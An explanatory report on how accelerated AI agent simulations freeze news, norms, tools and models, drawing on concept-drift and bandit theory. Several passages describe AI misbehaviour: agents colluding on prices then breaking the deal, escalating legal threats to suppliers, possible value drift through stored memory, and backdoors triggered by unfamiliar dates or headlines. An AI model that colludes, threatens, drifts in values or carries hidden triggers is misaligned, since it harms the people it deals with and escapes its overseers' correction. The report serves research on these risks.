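# Gradual Change in the World That Accelerated AI Agent Experiments Leave Out

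## What does an accelerated agent experiment hold still?

An accelerated agent experiment is a laboratory run that represents a much longer period of real use of an AI agent. An afternoon's run might represent half a year. Researchers use these runs to look for changes that build up slowly, because waiting months is expensive and the developer will often have replaced the model by then. The agent accumulates experience quickly during the run, while most of the world around it stays as it was on the first day.

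### The agent and its memory

A language model produces text in reply to text. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. In each round, the program shows the model a task and a record of what has happened so far, the model replies with an action, other software carries out the action, and the result is added to the record. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest agents in roughly this way. The language model an agent runs on is its base model, and the actions available to it, such as sending an email, searching the web, or querying a database, are its tools. Some tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

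The base model's weights, the numbers that result from training, do not change while people use it, and it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Developers therefore give agents persistent memory in the form of notes, logs or records that the agents keep between sessions and read later. Backlund and Petersson gave their agent a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database that it could search by similarity of meaning. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that this kind of memory keeps an agent changing even when its weights do not. An agent in its sixth month may run on the same model as in its first week, but it reads different notes before it acts.

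Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that those notes could change the agent's values. Herd expects developers to build agents that remember, because an agent that has to work out everything afresh each day would be about as hard to employ as a person who cannot form new memories. Most of what such an agent learns will be harmless, like which folder to file a report in. But an agent applies its goals through its beliefs about the world, so a new belief can change what the agent does in pursuit of a goal even when the wording of the goal stays the same. Herd's example is an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. If it concludes that "people" includes some animals or some AIs, and stores that conclusion, it will then apply the same three values to them too. Herd compares this to a child who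 learns where meat comes from and becomes vegetarian.

In April 2025 Herd had little evidence for this beyond anecdotes, mostly reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware after long use, and he knew of no agent with the kind of self-directed memory he had in mind. But he argued that researchers could immediately test the idea in simple text environments. There is now some evidence for the first half of the argument, that memory affects what agents do. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared the settings that agents chose when calling a tool with neutral memories and with biased ones. Biased memories made the settings worse in every model tested, and a small share of biased memories had nearly the full effect. These results don't show whether memory can also change an agent's goals.

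Here, value drift means a lasting change in what an agent pursues or treats as acceptable, as shown by its conduct. It is closely related to goal drift, which *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as behaviour moving away from the original instructions because of biases built up in memory. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes goal drift from a loss of accuracy, which is a useful distinction. An agent that forgets a delivery date has become less reliable, while one that starts lying to suppliers after months of being lied to has drifted. Some long simulations already try to measure such changes. *MicroVerse* (2026), for instance, tracks how agents' descriptions of their own identity shift over time.

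### One run, day by day

Vending-Bench is a good example of an accelerated run, though the founders of Andon Labs built it to test whether models stay coherent over long stretches, not to study values. The agent runs a simulated vending machine with twelve slots. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day.

Time passes only when the agent does something. Each tool moves the simulated clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, except for one that just skips to the next morning. Each morning the agent learns what customers bought and whether it has new email. It might then check its balance, write to a wholesaler and send out a sub-agent, a second program that acts as the human or robot who stocks the shelves, collects the cash and sets the prices. Goods arrive a few simulated days after an order.

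Backlund and Petersson had to simulate two groups of people. When the agent emails a wholesaler that really exists, the language model GPT-4o writes the reply, drawing on what the search engine Perplexity finds about the firm. The customers are a formula. For each product GPT-4o sets three numbers: a normal level of sales, a reference price, and an elasticity, which says how strongly sales fall as the price rises. The simulator stores these numbers and once a day computes

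sales = normal sales × price effect × weekday × month × weather × variety + noise,

rounding the result and capping it at the stock in the machine. The variety term rewards a sensible range of products and penalises clutter.

Sales in this world are higher on a sunny June weekend than on a rainy Monday in February, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed the weekend effect in its best run. But weekdays, seasons and weather repeat in cycles, and the three stored numbers never change. No customer loses the taste for sugary drinks. The fee, instructions, tools and base model also stay the same throughout.

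A run stops after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay its fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens (word fragments) and took five to ten hours. The longest, by OpenAI's o3-mini, reached simulated day 222, so if it took the usual time, the agent's calendar moved 500 to 1,000 times faster than real time. One quoted log has a simulated date in mid-February 2025. A 222-day run starting around then would end in about September on the agent's calendar, but the search engine, the one place where the real world enters the simulation, could return nothing newer than the actual day of the run.

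The agents' behavior changed a good deal even though their world did not. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery had arrived, and from then on treated the goods as missing, although the supplier had shipped them. It wrote to the supplier every day, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from thirty days to one second. This seems better described as a loss of coherence built on one false belief than as a decline in the agent's standards for dealing with people, though the emails alone might suggest the latter. The real advantage of an unchanging world is that no change in the supplier or the market can explain the escalation. Persistent memory probably had less to do with these episodes than one might guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad but never read them back, so they could not have changed its values.

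Vending-Bench 2, the successor, runs for a full simulated year. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and it scores each model by its average bank balance at the end of the year over five runs. Epoch AI does not describe any of these problems becoming more common as the year goes on. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run rival machines on the same street for a simulated year. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price by email and soon undercut it. The market in this competitive version does change, but the agents cause the changes.

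*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer simulator, has the same pattern in its demand formula. It puts one agent in charge of 20 machines for 180 simulated days and multiplies each machine's demand by a random factor. The factor carries over from one day to the next, so a good spell can last a while, but it averages one, and demand returns to its usual level.

### Cutting the waiting and cutting the steps

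There are two quite different ways to fit a year into a few hours, and most runs mix them.

One way to speed up an experiment is to cut only the waiting. A real vending agent is idle nearly all the time, waiting for a reply to an email or for morning after closing time. A simulator can skip those gaps and still let the agent take every step it would have taken, so a year takes less real time but the agent's history is just as long.

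The other approach is to cut steps as well, so that a few actions represent many. In *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, Luo (2026) ran a society of five agents for 52 simulated weeks in roughly 33 to 40 hours. The agents planned a week at a time and filled four blocks of activity a day. One full run produced about 4,400 activity records, fewer than 900 per agent for the year. Zhu and colleagues go further and represent an agent's working life as 50 to 200 conversation sessions.

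Vending-Bench cuts some of the waiting by skipping to the next morning, and some of the steps by replacing customers with a formula, so no customer writes to complain or haggle. With 2,000 messages over 222 days, it averages about nine a day.

The two are not as separate as they look, because some agents keep checking for a change and use up steps while they wait, so shortening the wait removes steps too. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026) observe in *SentinelBench* that many agent workflows assume that nothing important happens unless the agent makes it happen. Their own tasks replay scripted events that the agent has to notice, such as a job advert appearing on a page. Tasks last up to ten minutes by default. When they stretched tasks to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 agents that slept and checked again at intervals cost about ten times as much as agents with a tool for waiting on a condition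 ($4.65 against $0.48), and they completed fewer tasks.

Taking many steps also doesn't guarantee that an agent gains much experience. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists separate measures of a run's length, including tool calls, tokens, clock time, sessions and changes made to outside systems. In one of its examples, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes and made two changes to outside systems. It spent 81 turns waiting for an answer from a colleague who had never received the question.

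The choice between cutting waiting and cutting steps matters a lot for value drift. If Herd is right, drift comes from what an agent has stored. A run that cuts only the waiting still gives the agent a full year of stored experience, but leaves out a year of change in the world. Cutting steps also reduces the agent's experience, so finding no drift in such a run is weaker evidence that agents don't drift. In Luo's short comparison, 58% of the agents' solo activity texts were exact repeats when they had one activity slot a day, against 10% when they had four. Luo ran each version only once and draws no causal conclusion, but an agent whose diary mostly repeats itself has little new to learn from.

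### What stays the same, and what would have moved

Andon Labs also has a real vending machine to compare with the simulated ones. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and Anthropic presented it as the natural next step after Vending-Bench. By June 2026 the machine had been running for about a year, and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better. Hardly anything around the shop stayed the same over that time. The table compares the shop's history with a typical accelerated run. Only the tariff in the first row is invented.

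| Part of the agent's world | In a typical accelerated run | How it can move in a real year |
|---|---|---|
| News | Search results stop at the day of the run | A new tariff raises the price of imported sweets |
| Norms | Simulated people treat an AI shopkeeper the same way on day 300 as on day 1 | Office staff came to see an AI-run shop as normal, Anthropic reported |
| Tools | One list of tools, which keep working the same way | The shop gained a customer database, a web browser and payment links |
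| Mix of users | A formula or a fixed cast | Staff in New York and London joined, then reporters at the Wall Street Journal |
| Base model | One model from start to finish | Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave way to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 |

Some experiments do introduce changes. Zhu and colleagues replace the model partway through some runs, and *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) builds changes into 18 simulated workplaces. Still, Zhu and colleagues find that benchmarks generally assume a static environment.

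In some cases, freezing the world probably does little to distort what an experiment shows about value drift. Shi and colleagues tested their demand model, whose settings stay constant, against eight weeks of real sales not used to calibrate it, and its prediction came within 0.7% of the total volume. The model was far worse at predicting weekly sales for individual machines, and eight weeks is much shorter than a year, but a static world would have been adequate for a question about total sales over two months.

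Accelerated experiments run into trouble when the change under study depends on events in the world. Zhu and colleagues sort declines in an agent's reliability into four kinds. Two of them, losing details as memory is rewritten and confusing similar memories, get worse with use even if no fact changes. The other two, acting on outdated facts and losing knowledge when someone replaces the model, need an outside event. Something similar should hold for values. An agent could reach Herd's conclusion about "people" by reflecting on its own notes, and a frozen run would have a fair chance of catching that. It could also reach that conclusion after a year of reading about courts and companies that had begun to treat AI systems differently, but a frozen run would not include that news.

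Keeping the agents' world fixed can also change their behavior. In Luo's early tests, the agents began repeating their weekly reflections word for word after three to five weeks. After Luo varied the review questions, the repetition did not return in later short tests. A researcher who had kept the questions fixed might have reported that agents become rigid with age.

When an experiment lets everything change, its results are harder to explain, as Project Vend shows. The shop became better at refusing unwise discounts. Anthropic credits better prompts, but adds that customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals. The company had also changed the model and the tools, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the agent and how much from customers who had stopped asking. Separating the two would require measuring how much the customers had changed, and how fast.

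## How does machine learning describe and measure gradual change?

Machine-learning researchers have worked on measurements like these since the 1980s. They call the subject concept drift, a name that *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) credits to Schlimmer and Granger's 1986 work on learning from noisy data. The usual case is a classifier, such as a fraud detector, that a company trained on last year's transactions and still runs today. Much of the vocabulary and some of the mathematics also apply to agents.

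### What counts as drift

Let X stand for an input and Y for the right answer to it. For a fraud detector, X is a transaction and Y is "fraud" or "not fraud". For an agent, X is a request together with whatever else the agent can see at that moment, and Y is the response it ought to give. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define the concept at time t as the joint distribution P_t(X, Y), meaning the probability of each combination of input and right answer. Concept drift occurs between times t and u if

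P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y).

Chance variation is not drift. A support agent that gets nine refund requests on Monday and fourteen on Tuesday may have seen no drift, since one distribution can easily produce both numbers. Researchers disagree about whether seasonal changes count as drift. Žliobaitė leaves out cycles that a designer can predict with certainty, while Webb and colleagues include any regular return of an earlier concept. The weekday and monthly effects in Vending-Bench are drift only under the second definition. They are fairly harmless, because what an agent learns about one July will hold the next July.

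The joint distribution of inputs and answers is P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), where P(X) is the probability of each input and P(Y | X) is the probability that each answer is right for a given input. A change in P(X) is virtual drift, and a change in P(Y | X) is real drift. An agent that answers email for an online shop faces virtual drift if the shop starts selling shoes and questions about sizes grow from a tenth of all email to a third. It faces real drift if the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, because the question "Can I send this back after three weeks?" then needs a different answer.

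Virtual drift can still make an agent perform worse. An agent that answers size questions badly will make more mistakes once the shoes arrive, although no right answer has changed. But virtual drift is much easier to notice than real drift. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that inputs alone can reveal virtual drift, while detecting real drift typically requires labels, or known right answers. Agents' logs contain many inputs but rarely the response the agent should have given. The shop's owner could find the shoe questions by counting emails, but this would not reveal that an agent was still quoting the old return period.

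Real and virtual drift can be hard to tell apart. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives credit-card fraud as an example of both happening at once, with holiday spending as the real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as the virtual drift. The opposite labels seem more natural. Webb and colleagues treat a new form of fraud as a change in P(Y | X) for the transactions it affects, because a pattern of purchases that used to be innocent now suggests a crime.

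Whether a change counts as real drift also depends on what the input includes. Once Project Vend's shop served more than one office, the right answer to "Can I pick this up today?" depended on where the customer worked. If each request includes the sender's location, the arrival of London staff changes only P(X). If it doesn't, the same question now has a different mix of right answers, so their arrival causes real drift. Experimenters who record more context will therefore tend to find less real drift.

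Žliobaitė saw little practical reason to distinguish the two, because a change in which inputs go with each answer can also change which answer is most likely. The distinction seems worth making in research on value drift, because an agent that refuses more requests in December than in June may have become stricter, or it may have received more requests that it would also have refused in June.

Even a correct label for a change does not identify its cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If patients start arriving less ill, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes, even though the treatment has the same effect. The same could happen to an agent that records how often customers complain after it passes their case to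 a human. Hard cases lead to both handovers and complaints, so in a year of easier cases the records would show a different pattern, even if the effect of handovers had not changed.

### The shape of a change

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another all at once, as when a wholesaler switches off its old ordering system on a Friday night. In gradual drift, two distributions coexist for a while and the new one appears more and more often, as when an agent's suppliers move from email to a web portal one company at a time. In incremental drift, a single distribution moves through many intermediate ones, as when the price that customers consider fair for a can of cola slowly changes. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, such as the rush of gift orders in December.

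Webb and colleagues also describe the blip, a very short period under a different distribution, such as a one-day online sale on Cyber Monday. A system that adapts to the blip can lose accuracy afterwards if it fails to restore its earlier model. An agent with persistent memory would have the same problem if it wrote "customers expect 40% off" in its notes during the sale and still relied on that note the next day.

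Terms for drift are not standardized. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview of drift detectors, lists "concept shift" as another name for both real drift and sudden drift. The term "gradual" causes the most confusion. Webb and colleagues formally define drift as gradual if the distribution never moves more than a set amount within a set time, and they call the coexistence of two distributions "probabilistic drift". In everyday speech, "gradual change" covers both.

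Žliobaitė also points out that how frequent, fast or severe a change seems depends on the length of the period observed. If a company phases in a new rule over a month, an agent that handles 500 requests a day will meet about 15,000 requests during the transition and see a slow change. In an accelerated run that represents the same month with four sessions, the rule may change almost completely between one session and the next, so the gradual drift becomes nearly sudden.

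### How far and how fast

Webb and colleagues argued that the field needed numbers as well as categories. They start from a distance D between two distributions and leave the choice of distance open. In a later paper, Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all possible outcomes z:

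D(t, u) = ½ Σ |P_t(z) − P_u(z)|.

One distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. Four measures of a drift between times t and u are derived from a distance like this. The survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) still lists all four.

Suppose 60% of a support agent's requests concern billing in January and 40% do twelve months later. If the only categories are billing and everything else, the distance between the two distributions is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. This distance is the same whether the share falls steadily all year or first climbs to 70%, a distance of 0.1, and then drops to 40%, a distance of 0.3.

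| Measure | Formula | Steady fall from 60% to 40% | 60% to 70%, then 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift magnitude | D(t, u) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Duration | u − t | 12 months | 12 months |
| Path length | sum of D over n equal steps from t to u, as n grows without limit | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average drift rate | path length ÷ (u − t) | about 0.017 a month | about 0.033 a month |

The drift rate at time t is the drift D across a short interval centered on t, divided by the interval's length, as that length shrinks to zero. Formally, it is the limit of n × D(t − 1/(2n), t + 1/(2n)) as n goes to infinity.

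A researcher who compared only the first month with the last would see no difference between these years. An agent with persistent memory might end up quite different after each, because in the second year it would have had months to learn that billing questions were rising, and would then have had to unlearn it.

The rate also depends on the unit, except in a frozen run, where it is always zero. If the agent handles 20 requests a day, a steady fall over the year moves the distribution by about 0.00003 per request. A run that fits the year's whole fall into 200 requests has to move it by 0.001 per request, about 36 times as fast.

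These formulas assume known distributions, but an agent's log provides only samples. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests a month and the true share of billing questions stays at 50% all year. Chance alone will move the observed share by an average of five or six percentage points from one month to the next. The eleven month-to-month comparisons then add up to a path length of about 0.6, more than in either column of the table, although there was no drift. Chance affects magnitude less because magnitude uses only one comparison.

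Inputs with many variables cause a different problem. Webb and colleagues prove in the 2017 paper that total variation distance never falls as variables are added, so such data will often score close to 1 just because small differences add up. Text is an extreme case. Hardly any two emails are word for word the same, so last week's emails and this week's will seem almost entirely different, however little has changed. The paper's remedy is to measure a few variables at a time, which for an agent could mean the topic, the language or the type of customer.

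Researchers measured drift in electricity data from two Australian states by comparing the 30 days before each date with the 30 days after it. Drift in the inputs jumped in May 1997, when a trial market between the states began. Measuring each variable separately showed that the jump came from price and demand in Victoria and from power transfers between the states, while the New South Wales figures drifted about as much as before. In airline data, the measured drift depended on the length of the periods compared. Day-to-day comparisons showed large swings around weekends, but the first week as a whole was almost identical to the second.

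### Why a moving world punishes long memory

Drift affects how much an agent should remember. Suppose an agent observes a quantity once a day, such as the number of crates a customer orders, and estimates today's mean by averaging its last n observations. Each observation is the true mean plus random noise with standard deviation s, and the true mean moves by d every day in the same direction.

A longer memory helps with the noise, because averaging n observations cuts the variance to s²/n. It also makes the estimate stale. The observations are about n/2 days old on average, so the estimate lags behind the true mean by about dn/2, and squaring that gives d²n²/4. The expected squared error is therefore roughly

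s²/n + d²n²/4.

The error is smallest when its slope, −s²/n² + d²n/2, is zero, which happens at a memory length of n = (2s²/d²)^(1/3). With s = 1 and d = 0.01, the best memory length is about 27 days.

| Observations averaged (n) | Error from noise | Error from staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 27 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
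| 365 | 0.00 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

An agent that averages a whole year of observations does worse here than one that uses only the latest. The daily change is a hundredth of the noise, so nobody would notice it in a week of this data.

If d = 0, as in an accelerated experiment where the world is frozen, the staleness term disappears, every extra observation helps, and the best memory is unlimited. Stale memories, which were right when written but no longer fit the world, can hardly arise in such an experiment. A researcher who used one to compare two memory designs would probably find that the design that keeps everything does at least as well, and might recommend it even though it would fail in real use.

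The best memory length depends on how the mean moves. Suppose it still moves 0.01 a day, but up or down at random. Many steps then cancel out, so the staleness term becomes about d²n/3, and the best memory length rises to √3 × s/d, or about 173 days. The path length per day is the same as before, but the magnitude over any long period is usually much smaller, so a long memory adds less error. Some facts, such as the shop's return period, come without noise. For these the best memory is the latest note, since averaging 30 days with 14 would give a wrong answer. No single rule for how long an agent should keep its notes will suit both customers' tastes and company policies.

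The formula describes the trade-off but can't predict what a particular agent will do, because a language model does not literally average its notes and may discount old entries if they are dated. The trade-off is quite general, though. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe it for a classifier trained on the latest r examples when the distribution moves by at most Δ per step. The error from limited data is of order √(ν/r), where ν measures how flexible the set of candidate classifiers is, and the error from drift is of order rΔ. The best r is of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), so it is inversely proportional to the two-thirds power of the drift rate, as in the averaging example. If drift becomes eight times as fast, the best r is a quarter as large.

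Earlier methods needed an upper limit on the drift rate in advance, which people rarely have. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't need one. It starts with the most recent example and keeps doubling the window until the data in the doubled window differ from the data in the current one by more than sampling error would explain. If nothing is drifting, it does almost as well as a method that always uses all the data.

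### A limited budget of change

Mazzetto and Upfal's learner only observes, whereas an agent also has to act, and it often learns only about the options it tries. Researchers study this problem with the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses among K slot machines with unknown payouts. A vending agent that picks one of K wholesalers each morning is in much the same position, since it doesn't learn what deals the others would have offered.

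Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, introduced a simple way to limit how much such a problem may change. They give the world a variation budget V, a cap on the sum of all its step-by-step changes over T steps. The world can spend it slowly, in a few shocks or all at the beginning. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, then applied the budget to bandits, counting at each step the largest change in any machine's average payout. They measure a strategy by its regret, the amount by which it earns less than someone who always knows the best machine of the moment. In the worst case, the lowest regret that any strategy can guarantee is of order

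(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

They prove that no strategy can beat this, and they construct one that comes within a factor that grows only slowly with K.

If payouts never change, good strategies keep regret to order √T. With a fixed budget of change, the agent's loss per step still shrinks, but more slowly, as (KV/T)^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many steps. If the budget grows in proportion to T, as it does under steady drift, the loss per step stops shrinking. The averaging agent has the same limit, because its error of about 0.06 would be no smaller after ten years than after one.

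The near-optimal strategy discards everything it has learned and starts again at regular intervals of order (T/V)^(2/3). Under a steady drift of d per step, V is d × T, so the interval varies as d^(−2/3), as the best memory length does in the averaging example. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that resetting periodically, keeping a sliding window of recent data and gradually discounting old data can all reach the best possible rate of regret. So, at least up to a constant factor, the method of forgetting matters less than its speed.

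Besbes and colleagues also simulated two machines whose payouts rose and fell in waves. They spread a variation budget of 3 over the whole run in one version and used it all in the first third in the other. In both, regret grew at roughly the predicted rate, T^(2/3). When they let the budget grow almost in proportion to T, the exponent rose to about 1.

These are worst-case results, and an agent may do better in an ordinary year. They still suggest that both common kinds of accelerated run distort the value of experience, in opposite directions. A frozen run has V = 0, so it exaggerates how much an agent gains from a long history. A run that packs a real year's change into a hundredth of the steps keeps V the same but shrinks T, which raises the bound on loss per step by a factor of about 4.6. A short experiment can match either the total change in a real year or the rate of change per step,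 but not both.

### Where the agent's world fits, and where it doesn't

The next table applies these categories to the parts of an agent's world that accelerated runs usually hold fixed. The entries are judgements about the typical case.

| Part of the agent's world | Kind of drift | Usual pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Real, and virtual when people start asking about new topics | Sudden, with many blips | The answer to "Who is prime minister?" after an election |
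| Norms | Real | Incremental or gradual | How openly a shop's agent should say that it is an AI |
| Tools | Real | Sudden for each tool | An MCP server renames a field that the agent fills in |
| Mix of users | Virtual if the agent can see who is asking, otherwise partly real | Gradual, often recurring | A second office starts using the shop |
| Base model | None | Sudden | The company replaces the model and keeps the notes |

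A new tool is a special kind of real drift. Webb and colleagues describe a business that predicts which option a visitor will choose on a web page. When the business adds an option, a new class appears that is not in any past data. Similarly, when an agent gains a payment tool, the best response to some requests becomes an action that did not exist when the agent wrote its notes. Most tool changes affect only a small part of what an agent does, which Webb and colleagues call subconcept drift. If one field in one tool has a new name, nearly all the agent's other notes are still correct. This is a reason to doubt that agents should copy the bandit strategy and forget everything at intervals.

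The base model has no drift type because a model swap leaves P(X, Y) untouched. Users send the same requests, and the same answers are right. The thing that changes is the agent's own rule for turning inputs into responses. Call that rule f_t. The agent's error rate at time t is

the probability, under P_t, that f_t(X) ≠ Y.

Concept drift is a change in P_t. A model swap is a change in f_t, and so is value drift, because an agent whose notes have changed its conduct responds differently to the same request. The standard definitions therefore describe the environment in a value drift study well, but they don't cover value drift itself. Barboza and colleagues' finer causal categories have the same gap, because each is a change in the process that generates the data.

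A rise in a model's error rate doesn't show whether the world or the model changed. Many drift detectors monitor a model's errors and raise an alarm when they increase, so they would also go off after a bad model swap in an unchanged world. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly approves 5% of return requests in March and 9% in June. The cause could be a shorter return period that nobody told the agent about, or a more lenient base model that the company installed in May. The agent's own notes about sympathetic customers could also have made it more lenient, which would be value drift.

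The definitions also need a right answer Y. Company policy gives one for return periods, but people disagree about norms. Webb and colleagues' version can handle some disagreement because it allows one input to have several right answers, each with a probability. If 30% of people approve when an AI shopkeeper haggles with a regular customer, and 45% do two years later, then P(Y | X) for that request has changed by 0.15. Calculating this change requires asking comparable groups of people the same question both times.

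## How do news and norms shift around an agent, and how do language models respond?

News is easier to track than norms because most events have a date and archives store them in order. News also changes fast enough to matter here, since a government, the price of cocoa and the list of newest AI models can all change within the half-year that an accelerated experiment represents.

### What a model misses after its training cutoff

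A language model's background knowledge comes from text that its developer collected before a date called the training cutoff. An agent learns about later events only from text it reads while working, such as search results, emails or its own notes. In real use, the gap between the cutoff and the present grows daily until someone replaces the model. In a run that takes one afternoon, the gap hardly changes, whatever date the simulated calendar shows.

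Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tested how language models' accuracy on questions about the news changes as the events become more recent. For each day from January 2020 to December 2024, they picked six news articles and had a language model turn them into questions that nobody could have answered with certainty the day before. One question was which streaming service would carry the film *The First Omen* by May 2024. They put 16,783 true-or-false questions and 14,727 multiple-choice questions to eight models, at first without search. Average accuracy on the true-or-false questions fell from 64.68% at the start of the period to 50.74% at the end, which is about what guessing achieves. On the multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%, it fell from 58.30% to 51.69%.

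The decline starts before the training cutoff. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 4% a year before its April 2023 cutoff and, as expected, faster afterwards, by about 19% a year. But its true-or-false accuracy fell faster before the cutoff than after it. Dai and colleagues think models know the last months before a cutoff poorly because the training data contain little about them. Refusals also account for part of the measured decline. Two Mistral models dropped below 50% on true-or-false questions because they increasingly declined to predict, and the scoring counted that as a wrong answer.

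When search gave the models five relevant articles from before the event, accuracy generally rose but still fell over the years. Given the article that contained the answer, the models were about 90% accurate, but most did somewhat worse on later articles. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representation of the world was outdated, which made them worse at understanding recent news. The questions may also have contributed to the decline, since other language models wrote them, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an outdated question-writer could introduce its own biases. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its own knowledge cutoff than with no articles at all.

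All eight models are now old, so their accuracy levels are a poor guide to those of current models. A shop's agent also rarely has to forecast anything. But the finding that a search tool doesn't fully make up for an old model still applies, so a run that freezes the news leaves out some errors that would appear in real use even if the agent could look everything up.

In the same data, the more often a word had appeared in headlines over the past 100 days, the more likely it was to appear the next day, and the relationship was close to linear. What an agent reads today is therefore a fair guide to what people will ask it tomorrow. A simulator that drew headlines at random from a whole year would lose this pattern and make the world seem more erratic than it is.

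### The date itself changes answers

Many developers and service providers tell a model the current date in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the first request. An experimenter running an agent through a simulated year will usually move that date forward. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the model changes when the date does.

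Two tests estimate which year a model treats as the present. The first gives the model a fragment such as "In 1960 there" and checks whether the next verb is more likely to be in the past tense or in the present or future tense. The model's implied present is the first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely. In 13 models not yet trained for conversation, the implied present was on average within about ten months of the training cutoff. The second test asks the model for the current year.

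The researchers then changed the current year given in the system prompt, trying 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A small model they had trained to expect a year there stated the new year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%, and its implied present stayed between 2019 and 2030. Larger models did better. The best of the other models, Qwen3.5-27B, stated the right year every time but shifted its tenses for just over half of the target years.

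Verb tense matters little for a vending agent, but the concern for value drift is that other habits from training might behave the same way. An agent told it is 2028 might write "2028" on its invoices but still treat people according to the manners of 2024. Nobody has shown this for manners, but the finding is a reason not to treat a new date in the prompt as a substitute for a world that has changed.

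The date in a system prompt also has unintended effects. *Dating the Model* (2026) varied this date for 9 models on 6 datasets and found that it changed their accuracy and reordered leaderboards, with a larger effect than technical settings such as batch size. In one comparison, accuracy varied across dates by 0.78% of its average, the same as across six rewordings of the system prompt. For a model with 70% accuracy, that is a typical deviation of about half a percentage point. The models were more sensitive to the date when they reasoned step by step. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) adds that the software often copies the date from the computer's clock and that researchers rarely log it, so they may be unable to repeat a run exactly even a day later.

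These studies concern accuracy, and half a point is small. But a study of value drift looks for small, slow trends, and the prompt goes through 365 different dates in a simulated year. Any effect of the dates will show up in the results as change over time.

Dates on individual documents matter far more. The 2026 paper *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* tested questions whose answers had changed between two points in time, and swapped the collection dates shown with the retrieved Wikipedia text. In one comparison on 497 pages, Qwen2.5-7B then gave the later answer about 39 percentage points less often and the earlier answer 37 points more often. Publication dates, last-modified dates and even dates that the prompt marked as irrelevant also changed answers. An agent that keeps dated notes will probably rely on the dates when two notes disagree.

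### When an unfamiliar date looks like a test

A date or headline from after the cutoff can also affect conduct more directly, by activating a backdoor, which is a behavior that someone has trained into a model and that appears only in the presence of a trigger. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 on adversaries who bring out such behavior by manipulating the current year. Recent headlines could also serve as a trigger, since they cannot have appeared in the model's training data. An accelerated run whose search results stop on the day of the run would miss a behavior triggered by later news. If that behavior appeared in real use, it would look like sudden value drift, even though the agent's experience had not contributed to it.

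Models without a backdoor can also react oddly to a date. The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes using Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI when Google released the model in November 2025. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model placed that date in the future, decided that GPT-5 was not a real model, and treated the newsletter as fiction. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar experience a day before the release. The model insisted that it was still 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it, and news articles and search screenshots did not persuade it.

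These are anecdotes about one model, and the cause is unclear. A commenter on the post *Gemini's hypothetical present* wondered whether the behavior was a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. These attacks often include strange claims about the model's situation, so a model that has learned to distrust such claims might also distrust real news.

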